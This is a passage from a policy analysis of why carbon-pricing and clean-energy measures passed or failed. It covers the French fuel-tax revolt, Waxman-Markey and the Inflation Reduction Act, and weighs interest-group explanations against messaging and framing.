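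Douenne and Fabre's explanation is motivated reasoning, in which people who already dislike a tax look for reasons to disbelieve good news about it. Respondents who belonged to the yellow vests were 17 points less likely to correct a mistake than opponents of the movement. The gap between supporters and opponents of the tax was also widest among the highly educated, which suggests that the problem was not simple confusion. But a yellow vest who had stopped trusting official figures would have answered the same way, as would someone who was unsure of the outcome and preferred to assume the worst. In the abstract of the published version, *Yellow Vests, Pessimistic Beliefs, and Carbon Tax Aversion* (2022), Douenne and Fabre more cautiously describe the results as consistent with "distrust, uncertainty, or motivated reasoning".

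When people's beliefs did change, so did their support for the tax. The researchers had randomly varied both the information people received and the income limit for a dividend paid only to poorer adults, so they could estimate how much each belief mattered. Believing that they would not lose financially raised people's acceptance of the tax by about 40 percentage points, as did believing that it would help the environment. Believing that it favoured the poor added 27 points. The researchers calculate that approval might reach 90 percent if every mistaken belief were corrected. That figure is hard to rely on because it assumes that the many people who rejected the information would respond like the few who accepted it.

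The timing of the survey also matters. Douenne and Fabre cite an earlier poll in which 48 percent of the French accepted a higher carbon tax, and they compare the later collapse in support to the fall during Washington's 2018 campaign. The two French surveys asked about different measures, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Still, a dividend that only 10 percent approved of in March 2019 might have had much more support in 2014, before the revolt.

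### Why drivers revolted

Rising oil prices best explain the timing of the revolt. Parliament had approved the whole tax schedule in 2017 without trouble, and de Perthuis and Faure identify dearer oil as the main cause of the rise in fuel bills over the following year. Protesters could press their government to cancel the tax, but they had no such influence over world oil prices. Malliet, in *Les impacts de la fiscalité carbone sur les ménages*, argues that the fuel tax alone cannot explain the movement and that it united people who already resented their shrinking purchasing power.

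They also resented how the state used the money. Desquinabo (2025), in a note for the Institut Rousseau, a think tank, calculates that energy taxes, including the carbon component, have risen by more than €20 billion a year since 2013, and that only a fifth of this went to helping households switch away from fossil fuels. Most of the rest paid for tax cuts for companies and the better-off. Some help did exist in 2018, including an "energy cheque" for poorer households that was due to rise from an average of €150 to €200, but they could spend it only on home energy or renovation, not on motor fuel.

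The 2018 budget law that accelerated the carbon tax also replaced France's general wealth tax with a narrower one on real estate. People could conclude that drivers were paying for a tax cut for the rich. This probably made the fuel tax look more unfair, which fits Desquinabo's accounts. How much it added to the protests is unknown, because fuel prices would have risen just as fast if the wealth tax had stayed in place.

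The government's own budget documents gave people reason to distrust it. Ministers defended the increases as climate policy, but the official assessment of the 2018 budget said the government had set the value of a tonne of carbon according to "budgetary objectives". The Conseil des prélèvements obligatoires, which quotes the passage, concluded that the government had raised the tax faster to bring in revenue, not to meet a tougher climate target. Protesters who called the carbon tax a way to raise money were therefore partly right. This distrust also helps to explain why survey respondents a few months later dismissed a promised dividend, which the survey had introduced as something "the government" was studying.

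A fuel tax is meant to make people drive less or change their car, and many of those who paid most could do neither quickly. De Perthuis and Faure call the support for low-income households with little or no alternative to the car very weak. The same complaint, on behalf of rural residents, appeared in an amendment in the Assemblée nationale against the January increase. The lack of alternatives explains why the tax hurt these drivers more than others, but they had lacked alternatives since 2014, so it cannot explain why they revolted in 2018.

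In one written answer in the Assemblée nationale, ministers described a tax system that favoured work and weighed more heavily on pollution. In another, they said that fuel taxes should reflect the damage that driving does to both the air and the climate. These answers contain a co-benefit argument, an appeal to fairness and an ordinary climate argument, but no warning of catastrophe. Bureau, Henriet and Schubert, in *Pour le climat : une taxe juste, pas juste une taxe*, cite a poll from October 2018, a month before the protests, in which 85 percent of the French were worried about global warming. That worry evidently did not make people willing to pay this tax, and the clean-air case for the diesel catch-up did not save that increase either.

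The speed of the tax increases is another possible cause. Sweden raised its carbon tax from €27 a tonne in 1991 to €120 in 2018, an average of 5.7 percent a year, whereas the French rate grew by 58.9 percent a year between 2014 and 2018. The Conseil des prélèvements obligatoires believes the gradual pace helped Swedes accept the tax. Swedes may also have trusted their government more or found it easier to heat their homes without oil, and a comparison of two countries cannot separate these effects.

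The same difficulty applies to every cause on the list, because all of them were present in France at once. We can't observe how 2018 would have gone with cheap oil, or with the dividend that the Constitutional Council struck down in 2009. Canada sent carbon-tax rebates to households and still abandoned its consumer charge in 2025, so rebates don't guarantee that a carbon tax will last, though France might have avoided a revolt if it had paid them from the start.

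## How the Inflation Reduction Act passed

In June 2009, thirteen years before the Inflation Reduction Act became law, the House of Representatives passed a bill setting a national limit on greenhouse gas emissions. The bill's leading supporters promoted it as a source of jobs, but it never reached a vote in the Senate. The popular story that Congress rejected warnings of disaster and later accepted a promise of jobs is therefore wrong about the earlier campaign.

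### The jobs bill of 2009

The American Clean Energy and Security Act, usually known as Waxman-Markey after its two main authors, would have capped emissions across the economy and let companies trade permits to emit. It would also have required renewable energy and efficiency savings to cover 20 percent of electricity demand by 2020. The EPA estimated that the bill would cost a household $80 to $111 a year. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of bills for Congress, put the figure at $175, according to EESI, an environmental policy institute in Washington.

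The House passed the Waxman-Markey bill on 26 June 2009 by 219 votes to 212. Neither chamber had passed an economy-wide emissions cap before, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *2009 Scorecard Vote*. Eight Republicans voted for the bill and 44 Democrats voted against it, according to Global Energy Monitor's *Waxman-Markey Climate Bill*.

The bill's official title, as given in GovInfo's *American Clean Energy and Security Act of 2009* (2009), puts jobs first among its aims, which are to "create clean energy jobs, achieve energy independence, reduce global warming pollution" and move to a clean energy economy. The day before the vote, Obama (2009) said in *Remarks of President Barack Obama*, "Make no mistake: this is a jobs bill." He promised millions of jobs, said that the nation leading in clean energy would lead the century's economy, and said that in ten years the bill would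 cost the average American about the price of a postage stamp a day. Speaker Nancy Pelosi (2009) closed the debate by asking members to remember four words, "jobs, jobs, jobs, and jobs".

Jay Inslee, then a congressman and later the governor who signed Washington State's carbon price, made the same case in a speech. He promised more energy independence, less pollution and, "most importantly", millions of new jobs (*American Clean Energy and Security Act*). After the vote, Sheila Jackson-Lee of Texas told the House that the bill would create 1.7 million jobs (Congressional Record, 2009).

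These speeches mix co-benefit and industrial-policy framing. Pelosi's written remarks, which a supporter of the 2022 Act could have reused almost unchanged, promised technology "made in America" and jobs that companies could not ship overseas.

Some supporters did warn of disaster. Connolly, in *Connolly Statement on American Clean Energy and Security Act*, called climate change "an existential threat". That October Waxman (2009), in *Clean Energy Bill Can Boost Economy, Independence*, listed catastrophic climate change alongside dependence on foreign oil and a weak economy. Outside Congress, Al Gore's Alliance for Climate Protection was spending $80 to $100 million a year to persuade Americans that the climate crisis was urgent. These few speeches can't establish how often each argument came up in the debate, which fills more than sixty pages according to the index in GovInfo's *American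 Clean Energy and Security Act*. But the president, the Speaker and the bill's title all put jobs first. A campaign built mainly on co-benefits had therefore failed in Congress well before I-1631 failed in Washington State.

Opponents talked about jobs and prices too. Rogers (2009), in *American Clean Energy and Security Act of 2009*, called the bill "the single largest energy tax in United States history". Louie Gohmert of Texas said after the vote that more than 600 people had come to a job fair in his district, and that local manufacturers expected the bill to eliminate more jobs. Mark Souder of Indiana described steel mills that needed enormous amounts of energy in a region that got most of its power from coal. The jobs argument for a carbon price has a weakness here, because a congressman can name the mill that will pay more for electricity, while many of the promised jobs are at companies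 that do not exist yet.

### Why the Senate never voted

Most bills need the support of 60 of the 100 senators to overcome a filibuster, in which a minority prolongs debate indefinitely. Democrats and their allies held 60 seats for part of 2009 and early 2010, but some of those senators represented coal and oil states. *Naming the Problem*, by the Harvard political scientist Skocpol (2013), explains that supporters of climate legislation therefore needed some Republicans and expected help from John McCain, who had repeatedly co-sponsored bills to control carbon emissions.

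During the summer recess of 2009, protesters from the Tea Party, a conservative movement, confronted Democrats at local meetings, while well-funded advertisements targeted senators. McCain and other Republicans withdrew, and successive attempts at compromise failed. In July 2010 Harry Reid, the Democratic leader in the Senate, gave up on the bill because no version could get close to 60 votes.

Skocpol puts much of the blame on how environmental groups had prepared. The largest groups had joined companies in the US Climate Action Partnership, whose members each paid $100,000 a year and negotiated a detailed plan for a carbon market. The companies had a stronger bargaining position because, unlike the environmental groups, they could win favourable terms inside the partnership while their trade associations lobbied against the bill. The environmentalists steadily gave ground on free permits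 and offsets, and when their business partners could not deliver enough senators, they had few other ways to apply pressure.

Skocpol compares this with the successful campaign for health insurance reform, which ran at the same time. Health Care for America Now, a coalition of unions and community groups, raised $47 million over two years and organised in dozens of states before Obama took office. Climate campaigners had more money in total, but their Clean Energy Works campaign started only after the House had voted. It had about 200 organisers in 28 states and spent about $50 million on mass advertising. She also doubts that the recession made a climate law impossible, since Congress passed health reform during the same slump.

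The comparison is useful, but the two campaigns differed in more than organisation. Health reform had been a Democratic priority for decades, and its supporters completed it in March 2010 through a procedure that needed only a simple majority in the Senate, while cap-and-trade still needed 60 votes. Skocpol herself says that the 60-vote rule and the regional divisions among Democrats make cap-and-trade's defeat, in one respect, quite unsurprising.

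Two other facts make it harder to judge the message. The Carbon Tax Center's *Cap and trade post mortems overlook fatal flaw of hide the price* (2013) cites a May 2009 poll in which more than three-quarters of respondents had no idea what cap-and-trade meant. *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value*, from EPIC, an energy institute at the University of Chicago, reports that companies spent more than $700 million lobbying on the bill. That total includes spending by supporters and opponents, so it does not show that opponents' spending decided the result.

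One criticism is that the jobs message was too vague to work. Grist's *What Theda Skocpol gets right about the cap and trade fight* says that national advertisements promising "more jobs!" tried to please everyone and "rallied no one in particular", while the Tea Party was organised and passionate. A defender of co-benefit framing can reasonably reply that a better campaign would have named particular jobs for particular people. Campaigners had already talked about green jobs, public health and foreign oil during the losing fight, but Skocpol reports that after the defeat consultants urged environmentalists to talk about these even more and to avoid mentioning climate catastrophe.

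### What the 2022 Act offered

The Inflation Reduction Act, as Congress passed it, put no price on carbon dioxide. It mostly paid people and companies to choose cleaner technology, through tax credits that reduce the tax they owe. Power companies could claim credits for wind, solar, geothermal and other zero-emission electricity. Drivers could claim $7,500 for a new electric car and up to $4,000 for a used one. Manufacturers could claim credits for making batteries, solar panels and wind-turbine parts in the United States. The main exception was a charge on methane that oil and gas companies let escape.

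Earlier laws had also subsidised wind and solar power. What was new, according to *Can the U.S. fight climate change — and shift industrial policy?* (Good Authority, 2022), by Jonas Nahm of Johns Hopkins University and two colleagues, was that the value of the credits depended on where companies obtained their materials and made their products. The car credit had two halves, each worth $3,750. The first required at least 40 percent of the minerals in the battery to come from the United States or a country with which it has a free-trade agreement, and that share would rise by ten percentage points a year. The second required a rising share of the battery's parts to come from North America.

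The rules could work against the climate goal. China processed about two-thirds of the world's lithium, and Nahm and his colleagues expected few American-made cars to meet the mineral rule at first. They also expected trouble with Canada and Mexico, because the bonus credits for American-made turbines and solar panels made no exception for trade partners. The commitment to domestic industry was therefore part of the law's design as well as its framing, even though it meant somewhat slower progress on climate.

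The CBO initially estimated that the energy and climate provisions would cost about $390 billion over ten years. *US climate policy in flux*, an analysis by the Norwegian researcher Bang, uses $369 billion, the figure Democratic leaders announced. Forecasters at the time expected the Act to bring emissions to about 40 percent below their 2005 level by 2030. The Act also set a minimum tax on large companies and allowed Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, to negotiate drug prices. Its supporters could therefore say that it would shrink the federal deficit, whereas deficit reduction had never been the main argument of Waxman-Markey's supporters.

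### Fifty senators and a budget bill

Democrats held 50 Senate seats in 2022, and Vice President Kamala Harris could break a tie. That was enough to pass the Inflation Reduction Act through budget reconciliation. Under this procedure, Congress first adopts a budget resolution that instructs its committees to change spending or revenue. The Senate then limits debate on the resulting bill to 20 hours, so opponents cannot filibuster it.

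In return, the bill must stick to budget matters. Under the Byrd rule, a senator can object to any provision that has no effect on the budget, or only an incidental one, and keeping it then takes 60 votes. A tax credit easily meets this test, while an order to close coal plants would probably fail it. A carbon tax would also meet it, because it raises revenue, and Clinton's 1993 energy tax was part of a reconciliation bill. The procedure helps explain why Democrats did not write a ban or a national clean-power standard, but not why they chose subsidies over a carbon price.

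Democrats' first attempt was Build Back Better, a package that combined about $555 billion for climate and clean energy with child care, health care and other social programmes. One part would have paid utilities that added clean power fast enough and fined those that did not. Senator Joe Manchin of West Virginia, a state that produces coal and gas, opposed that part, and Democrats removed it in October 2021. The House passed the remaining package on 19 November by 220 votes to 213. A month later Manchin said on television that he could not vote for it, citing inflation and the national debt. With only 50 Senate seats, Democrats could not pass it without him.

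Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and fuel prices climbed. Manchin resumed private talks with Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, on a smaller bill. On 13 July the government reported annual inflation of 9.1 percent, and Manchin told Schumer that he would not support climate spending until he had seen the next month's inflation figures. But on 27 July the two men announced an agreement on a bill covering climate, drug prices and corporate tax, with a new name, the Inflation Reduction Act.

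Senator Kyrsten Sinema of Arizona, the other holdout, agreed a week later, after leaders dropped a tax increase on investment-fund managers. The Senate passed the bill on 7 August by 51 votes to 50, with Harris breaking the tie, and the House followed on 12 August by 220 to 207. No Republican in either chamber voted for it.

### Preparation, shocks and subsidies

Leah Stokes, a political scientist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, credits the Act's passage to years of preparation. According to a Harvard Belfer Center summary of her 2024 seminar, a 2018 United Nations report gave campaigners a target they used to judge politicians' plans, which was to cut global emissions by about 45 percent by 2030. Inslee ran for president on climate and published more than 200 pages of policy. His campaign failed, but the group Evergreen Action based a wider push for legislation on his plans.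 Other groups specialised in subjects such as household electrification or environmental justice and coordinated their lobbying.

According to Stokes, warnings of danger helped the Act pass. She lists scientists' and advocates' warnings about the stakes among the conditions that allowed it to pass in 2022, and the 2018 target created a sense of urgency that helped make climate a subject of national debate. Campaigners could then offer legislators jobs and cheaper energy as further reasons to act. If she is right, catastrophe framing helped set the party's agenda even though it was absent from the final bill's name.

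Stokes was part of Evergreen Action, so she knows the campaign well but has a stake in how people see it. She contrasts its broad "outside strategy" with the insider bargaining of 2009. Yet two senators settled the final text in private, so insider bargaining also worked in this case. Public organising may have kept the issue alive long enough for them to reach a deal.

Bang gives more weight to outside shocks. In her account, the pandemic strengthened the case for a green recovery programme, but two Democratic senators still refused to support the climate measures. The war in Ukraine then prolonged inflation and further disrupted supplies, which persuaded Manchin to support the measures. She adds that Democrats controlled both chambers, could use reconciliation, and wanted to act before the midterm elections. A coalition of environmentalists, unions, renewable-energy companies and progressive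 Democrats was ready with a programme that combined pollution cuts with environmental justice and new jobs.

An economic shock does not always help climate legislation, however. Waxman-Markey failed in the aftermath of the 2008 financial crisis, although the crisis did help clean-energy spending. In February 2009 Congress passed a stimulus law that, by Pelosi's count, included more than $69 billion for clean energy. Obama pointed to the jobs this money was creating when he argued for the carbon cap four months later. The same president and Congress thus made similar arguments for a subsidy and a carbon price within one year, but only the subsidy became law.

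This is better evidence that the instrument matters than any comparison between 2009 and 2022, because much less had changed. It is still imperfect, because the stimulus was an emergency measure and clean-energy money was only a small part of it.

| | Waxman-Markey, 2009 | Inflation Reduction Act, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Main climate instrument | Cap on emissions with tradable permits | Tax credits and other subsidies |
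| Prominent public arguments | Jobs, energy independence | Jobs, industry, prices |
| Democratic Senate seats, with allies | Up to 60 | 50 |
| Senate votes needed | 60 | 50 and the vice president |
| House Democrats voting no | 44 | 0 |
| Republican votes in the House | 8 | 0 |

The House votes suggest that the shift to subsidies helped keep Democrats united, since none of them had to defend a vote for higher energy prices. Republicans still opposed the 2022 Act unanimously. Democratic defections fell from 44 in 2009 to none in 2022, partly because the party had by then lost many of the coal and farming districts whose members had voted no in 2009.

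Nahm and his colleagues emphasize competition with China. A 2021 government review found that American clean-energy companies relied overwhelmingly on Chinese materials and components. Almost all the silicon wafers in solar panels, for example, came from China. Nahm and his colleagues explain what the Act's designers hoped to achieve, but do not claim that worry about China got the Act passed. The designers expected the main political effect to come later, as new factories opened in places where voters had cared little about climate change. The partial repeal of July 2025 was an early test of that hope.

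### What moved Manchin

Any Democratic senator could have stopped the bill, but Manchin had refused twice, so explaining why it passed means explaining why he changed his mind. Stokes argues that the war created agreement that the country needed more domestic energy, and that public pressure after his July refusal, including a harsh article she wrote for the New York Times, persuaded him to return. The Belfer Center's summary includes no quote from Manchin to support this.

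Neither explanation fits the dates perfectly. Russia had been at war with Ukraine for almost five months when Manchin refused again in July, so the war may explain why he kept negotiating, but not why he agreed two weeks later. Public pressure probably increased during those two weeks, but campaigners had been pressing him since 2021. His state had also voted heavily for Donald Trump, so criticism from environmentalists might have done him little harm there.

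He also obtained concessions. The Act barred the government from issuing new offshore wind leases unless it had recently offered large areas of seabed for oil and gas drilling. Democratic leaders promised him separate legislation to speed up permits for energy projects, including a gas pipeline in West Virginia. The battery rules matched another concern, which he had raised at an energy conference in Houston in March 2022, when he complained that electric cars would leave Americans waiting for batteries from a supply chain dominated by China. Because these terms changed what the government would do, a senator who wanted them had reason to hold out however Democrats described the bill.

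The comparison between Build Back Better and the Inflation Reduction Act is the closest thing here to a test of framing. The same 50 Democrats considered both bills within a year, most of the clean-energy tax credits carried over, and the second bill passed under a new name. But the comparison can't isolate the effect of the name, because negotiators also dropped the child-care programmes, reduced the climate spending, added the oil and gas leases and turned the package into one that was expected to reduce the deficit. Manchin had objected to inflation and debt, and a smaller bill that raised more money than it spent met that objection in a way that a new title on the old package probably would not have.

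The bill's title may still have helped Manchin. He had twice cited inflation as his reason for refusing, and he could now tell West Virginians that he had voted for a bill to reduce it, which would have been harder with a bill called Build Back Better. Such framing gives a legislator a public reason for a vote he has already negotiated in private. This is a smaller role than framing has in the popular story, and even this is an inference from what Manchin said and when.

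## Interest groups or messaging: comparing the cases

Supporters promised jobs for both the carbon cap proposed in 2009, which failed, and the tax credits proposed in 2022, which passed. Many political scientists conclude that a law's effect on people's incomes matters more than the reasons its supporters give. Their explanation starts by distinguishing concentrated interests, where a few organised parties each gain or lose a lot, from diffuse interests, where many unorganised people each gain or lose a little.

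### How five losers can beat ten million winners

The economist Mancur Olson set out the logic in the 1960s. Suppose a carbon-pricing law would cost five refineries $40 million each and give ten million residents cleaner air worth $30 each. The residents would gain $300 million and the refineries would lose $200 million. Suppose also that a $10 million advertising campaign would cut the law's chance of passing from 100% to 50%. A single refinery could pay for the whole campaign and still expect to come out $10 million ahead. A resident who gives $10 to support the law barely changes its chances, and if it passes she gets the cleaner air whether or not she gave, so most residents give nothing.

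A subsidy reverses the positions. A battery maker that stands to gain millions will lobby for it, while each taxpayer loses a few dollars and hardly notices. In *What About Emissions?*, Wei Peng of Princeton University contrasts the visible costs of carbon pricing with the concentrated benefits of incentives, and thinks this helps explain why governments often start with incentives.

*The new international politics of decarbonisation and climate preservation*, a British Academy paper, cites the political scientist Matto Mildenberger and says that fossil fuel producers can either pass the cost of climate policy on to customers or lobby to prevent it. In his 2020 book *Carbon Captured*, Mildenberger argues that polluting industries influence both sides of politics, because business owners press right-wing parties while industrial unions press left-wing ones. A change of government therefore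 does not remove their influence. Skocpol likewise expects unions with members in carbon industries to side with the companies on some carbon bills. The 44 House Democrats who voted against the Waxman-Markey bill fit this pattern, since many represented coal or farming districts.

Mildenberger and Michaël Aklin also dispute that free riding, in which a country leaves the cost of cutting emissions to others, is the main obstacle to climate policy. As Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023) summarise the argument in a published *Comment* on their article, if free riding were the main problem, countries would match each other's policies and do little without a formal agreement. Aklin and Mildenberger argue that the record does not fit this pattern, and that the real conflict is over who gains and who pays.

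That record does not rule out free riding, because a free-riding country would still make any cuts that paid for themselves at home. But free riding cannot explain why the same Congress funded clean energy in February 2009 and then failed to pass a carbon cap, since other countries could have taken advantage of either policy.

### Policies that create their own supporters

Olson's logic takes the competing groups as given. In 2020, Jeff Colgan, Jessica Green and Tom Hale proposed a model in which climate policy changes the groups themselves by changing what their property is worth. *Asset Revaluation and Beyond*, a review in E-International Relations, found the model "inspiring but also limited".

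The model has two kinds of asset. Oil fields and coal plants lose value as governments cut emissions, whereas coastal homes and fisheries lose value as the planet warms. Richer owners have more political power, so a policy that lowers the value of oil fields also weakens their owners in the next political fight. How hard people fight depends partly on whether they can sell the asset that is losing value. An investment fund can sell its oil shares quickly, but a coal miner cannot sell his training. The dispute becomes "existential" when people could lose their whole livelihood, not just some income.

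In her later book, *Existential Politics*, Green argues that owners of fossil assets stand to lose trillions, while owners of green assets are fewer and politically weaker. Yet she lists carbon pricing among the policies that cater to fossil owners. This seems to contradict the claim that industry defeats carbon prices, but industry may fight a high price and accept a low one with free permits. In 2009, companies negotiated for such permits while their trade associations opposed that year's climate bill.

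Fossil fuel ownership does not fully determine a country's position, since Norway produces a great deal of oil and is still relatively favourable to climate policy. Polluting industries also differ in whether they can become clean. A carmaker can switch to electric cars, but an oil company has no clean version of petrol to sell. According to *The Decarbonization Bargain*, a growing number of companies that pollute heavily but could stop have joined green groups in demanding public spending. A subsidy can therefore win over some of the companies that might join together to oppose a carbon price.

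### Subsidies first, prices later

Policy sequencing means using this effect on purpose. Jonas Meckling, Nina Kelsey, Eric Biber and John Zysman of the University of California, Berkeley, proposed it in *Science* in 2015. Their slogan was "Carrots buy sticks." According to the university's summary, *How to beat the climate crisis?* (2015), governments should begin with benefits for clean-energy companies and penalise polluters later. Subsidies help solar companies grow, the companies and their investors lobby for further climate policy, and the government eventually has enough support to price carbon.

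The early benefits should go to a small number of well-organised firms, because they are the most likely to lobby. This applies Olson's logic to climate policy. Kelsey accepted that subsidies might be less efficient than a carbon price, but argued that they could still lower the total cost if they sped up the process. According to *Step-by-Step* (2024), a post on the environmental law blog Legal Planet, she also coined the term "green spiral" for the way industry growth and ambitious policy can reinforce each other.

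The main evidence in the 2015 paper is a count of 54 countries, states and provinces that had priced carbon by 2013. *Incentives to use more clean energy work best* (Hulac, 2015) reported that about two-thirds of them had earlier adopted a feed-in tariff, a renewable portfolio standard, or both. A feed-in tariff guarantees renewable power producers a price for their electricity. A renewable portfolio standard requires utilities to get a minimum share of their power from renewable sources. Because the standard is a requirement rather than a subsidy, it is a "carrot" only for renewable power producers such as solar companies.

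The count includes only places that ended up with a carbon price. If two-thirds of the places without one had also supported renewables, the early support would have made no difference. Kelsey pointed to two failures, Australia and the US Congress, where strong renewable policies had not come first, but two examples are too few to show how common early support was in places without a carbon price. In addition, about 18 of the 54 places priced carbon without taking either of the earlier steps.

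Later research has the same limitation. Linsenmeier, Mohommad and Schwerhoff (2022), in *Policy sequencing towards carbon pricing among the world's largest emitters*, call sequencing an influential narrative "without much evidence" beyond particular policies, sectors and countries. Their working paper, *Policy Sequencing Towards Carbon Pricing* (2022), finds that every country they studied adopted carbon pricing late in its sequence of policies. But they too studied only countries that eventually adopted a national price. Governments may adopt easier policies first, in which case subsidies would come before carbon prices without helping to bring them about.

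Not every carbon price counts as a success for the strategy. Lilliestam et al. (2025), in *Sequencing, spending, and symbolism*, found that many low carbon taxes served mainly to raise revenue. Some governments set the tax low to avoid opposition and planned to increase it once companies had adapted. France started low and raised the rate, but drivers revolted in the tax's fifth year.

Supporters of sequencing acknowledge other risks. Meckling, Sterner and Wagner, in *Policy sequencing toward decarbonization*, warn of "rent capture", in which companies collect more public money than they need, and "lock-in", in which early choices become hard to reverse. A solar industry strong enough to win a carbon price can also defend a subsidy it no longer needs. Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues (2017), in *What Stands in the Way Becomes the Way*, therefore treat sequencing as a way to keep making policy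 stricter after the first subsidy.

The United States has not reached the second step. In Legal Planet's *The Inflation Reduction Act and the Sequencing of Climate Policy* (2022), Biber argued that the Act's subsidies would build support for later measures without threatening existing companies. He also argued that a carbon price passed too early, against stiff opposition, often becomes a token measure with many loopholes. Legal Planet's *Carrots Are More Durable Than Sticks* (November 2024) claimed that subsidies and tax credits are hard to repeal, but Congress repealed much of the Act eight months later. The Roosevelt Institute (2025), a progressive think tank, still recommended investment first and a carbon tax later. Washington State is a better example of the sequence, because its legislature passed several other climate measures before it capped emissions.

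### What messaging can change

People decide whether to support a law by what they think it will cost them, and their estimates can be badly wrong, as Douenne and Fabre found in France. In 2009, opponents of the American carbon cap claimed it would cost each family up to $3,100 a year, as Skocpol reports. The Congressional Budget Office estimated $175. If voters and legislators act on the larger figure, opponents have invented part of the cost that defeats the bill, and better communication might have reduced it.

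Messaging may also influence which interests organise. A Michigan car worker could see electric cars as a threat to her engine plant or as the reason a battery plant might open nearby. Her union's position may depend on which view its members hold, and campaigners can influence that view years before a vote. If so, the organised winners in Olson's account are partly a result of earlier persuasion. This is a better argument for messaging than the claim that a new slogan can rescue an unpopular bill, but it is harder to test because the effect would appear as a change in the coalition.

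Such persuasion is hard, however, because the French respondents accepted bad news about their own finances far more readily than good news. This makes a visible charge easier to oppose than to defend. Supporters of a subsidy seldom face that problem, so the choice of instrument affects how much messaging can help.

### A bill with no public behind it

Skocpol combines the two explanations. She argues that the 2009 carbon cap lacked a popular coalition because of both the bill's design and the way its supporters promoted it. Legal Planet's *On Carbon Pricing and Mass Climate Movements* (2024) presents the mass mobilisation she inspired as an alternative to sequencing. Sequencing relies on new companies for political pressure, whereas Skocpol looks to citizens' groups.

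In the campaign for the cap, insiders negotiated the details while pollsters and advertisers tried to win the public's general approval. The Clean Energy Works advertisements promised "Better Jobs, Less Pollution, and More Security", but the advertisers could not tell families what they would receive, because the bill consisted largely of deals among companies, unions and other organisations. Skocpol thinks the most the advertisers could have done was dramatise the threat of climate change in personal terms, and they rarely did even that. The advertising, like the speeches in Congress, was therefore not a test of catastrophe framing.

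She also thinks the insiders misunderstood Congress. In many parliamentary systems, a government with a majority can pass a bargain that business and campaign groups have already negotiated. American legislators answer to their own states and districts, and can ignore both the bargain and their party leaders. They can also ignore national polls, since public sympathy for the environment has been "broad but very shallow" for decades. In her view, they pay attention when organised voters at home demand something.

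Skocpol instead proposes the approach taken in a bill that Senators Maria Cantwell and Susan Collins introduced in December 2009. It would have sold emission permits and returned most of the money to the public, about $1,100 a year for a family of four. It was 39 pages long, against more than a thousand for cap-and-trade. Skocpol argues that unions, churches and pensioners' groups could rally behind such a payment, and that annual cheques would create supporters who defend the law, as Social Security pensions have done. She does not claim that the bill could have passed in 2010, because no broad movement supported it.

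Later evidence gives reason to doubt this remedy. Few French respondents approved of a carbon tax with a dividend, and Washington's voters put little value on the tax cuts in the 2016 initiative. Cheques might build support once people receive them, but a legislature has to pass the law first. Skocpol could reply that neither proposal had the kind of organised coalition she recommends. That is true, so the French and Washington evidence cannot settle whether a dividend would help a coalition to form.

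Skocpol also stresses the Republican Party's move to the right, which neither industry losses nor weak advertising fully explains. McCain, whose support climate campaigners had expected, faced a challenger from the right in his 2010 primary. Grist goes further, arguing that business interests no longer have the most influence in the party. But the party's shift is hard to separate from business influence, because wealthy opponents of regulation, including the Koch brothers, funded groups that pushed Republicans to the right.

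### The cases side by side

The last column gives the explanation that seems to fit each case best. "Interests" means the gains and losses of organised groups, and "visible costs" means charges that ordinary people notice.

| Measure | Main argument | Instrument | Who visibly pays | Who decided | Outcome | Best fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-energy stimulus, 2009 | Jobs | Public spending | No household directly | Congress | Passed | Interests |
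| Waxman-Markey, 2009–10 | Jobs, energy independence | Cap-and-trade | Energy companies and customers | Congress | Passed House, no Senate vote | Interests |
| I-732, 2016 | Cuts in other taxes | Carbon tax | Drivers, other energy users | Washington voters | Rejected | Visible costs, split coalition |
| I-1631, 2018 | Clean air, health, jobs | Carbon fee | Fuel companies, drivers | Washington voters | Rejected | Visible costs, opponents' messaging |
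| French fuel-tax rise, 2018 | Fairness, clean air, climate | Carbon and diesel taxes | Drivers | Parliament, then government | Approved, then cancelled | Visible costs |
| Climate Commitment Act, 2021 | Clean air, transport projects | Cap-and-invest | Fuel companies, later drivers | Washington legislature | Passed | Interests |
| Build Back Better, 2021 | Recovery, jobs, social programmes | Subsidies, public spending | No household directly | Congress | Passed House, failed in Senate | Neither clearly |
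| Inflation Reduction Act, 2022 | Jobs, industry, prices | Tax credits | No household directly | Congress | Passed | Interests, some messaging |
| I-2117, 2024 | Lower petrol prices | Repeal of cap-and-invest | Drivers, if the law stays | Washington voters | Repeal rejected | Neither clearly |

Co-benefit campaigns have both succeeded and failed. Supporters promised jobs from the stimulus and the Inflation Reduction Act, which passed, and from Waxman-Markey, I-1631 and Build Back Better, which did not. The promise of jobs therefore cannot by itself have decided the results. No measure in the table had catastrophe as its main argument, so the comparison is no evidence that warnings of disaster fail.

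The choice of policy instrument predicts the outcome somewhat better than the framing does. Four of the five attempts to introduce or raise a carbon price failed, while two of the three spending packages passed. Build Back Better is an important exception, because it offered clean-energy companies much the same gains as the Inflation Reduction Act and still failed.

Olson's account of organised losers explains Waxman-Markey better than it explains the other defeats. Opponents of I-732 spent less than half as much as its supporters, and some of the most damaging resistance came from groups that wanted a different climate policy. French drivers began their protest with an online petition and no industry lobby, although Olson's logic predicts that such a large, scattered group will rarely organise. In both cases ordinary people could see what they would pay. A measure can face visible costs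 without an organised industry against it, or the reverse.

Even visible costs did not always decide the outcome. Washington's legislature passed a carbon price three years after voters rejected one, and voters later kept it even though it had probably raised petrol prices. Legislators could negotiate over permits and spending until enough groups agreed, whereas voters could only accept or reject a finished text.

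### What would separate the explanations

Nine measures are too few to isolate a cause. Even a simple scheme with three framings, two instruments, two kinds of payer and two kinds of decision-maker gives 24 combinations, so at least 15 have no example in the table. The possible causes are also correlated. All three spending packages went through Congress, avoided direct charges on households and came with promises of jobs.

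These are also famous cases, chosen after their results were known, and a collection of forgotten subsidy bills might show many more failures. Later campaigns learned from earlier ones too. I-1631's backers wrote it in reaction to I-732, and Markey, who co-wrote the 2009 bill, later favoured a more open process, according to the Belfer Center's summary of Stokes's talk.

A case in which only one factor changed would be more informative. If a legislature rejected a carbon price when supporters warned of disaster, and the same members then passed the same bill after supporters argued for clean air instead, messaging would be the more likely cause. If a legislature passed a subsidy that supporters defended almost entirely as protection against catastrophe, the structural explanation would gain support. The 2018 field experiment in Washington came closest to this standard, but it did not compare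 warnings of disaster with promises of jobs.

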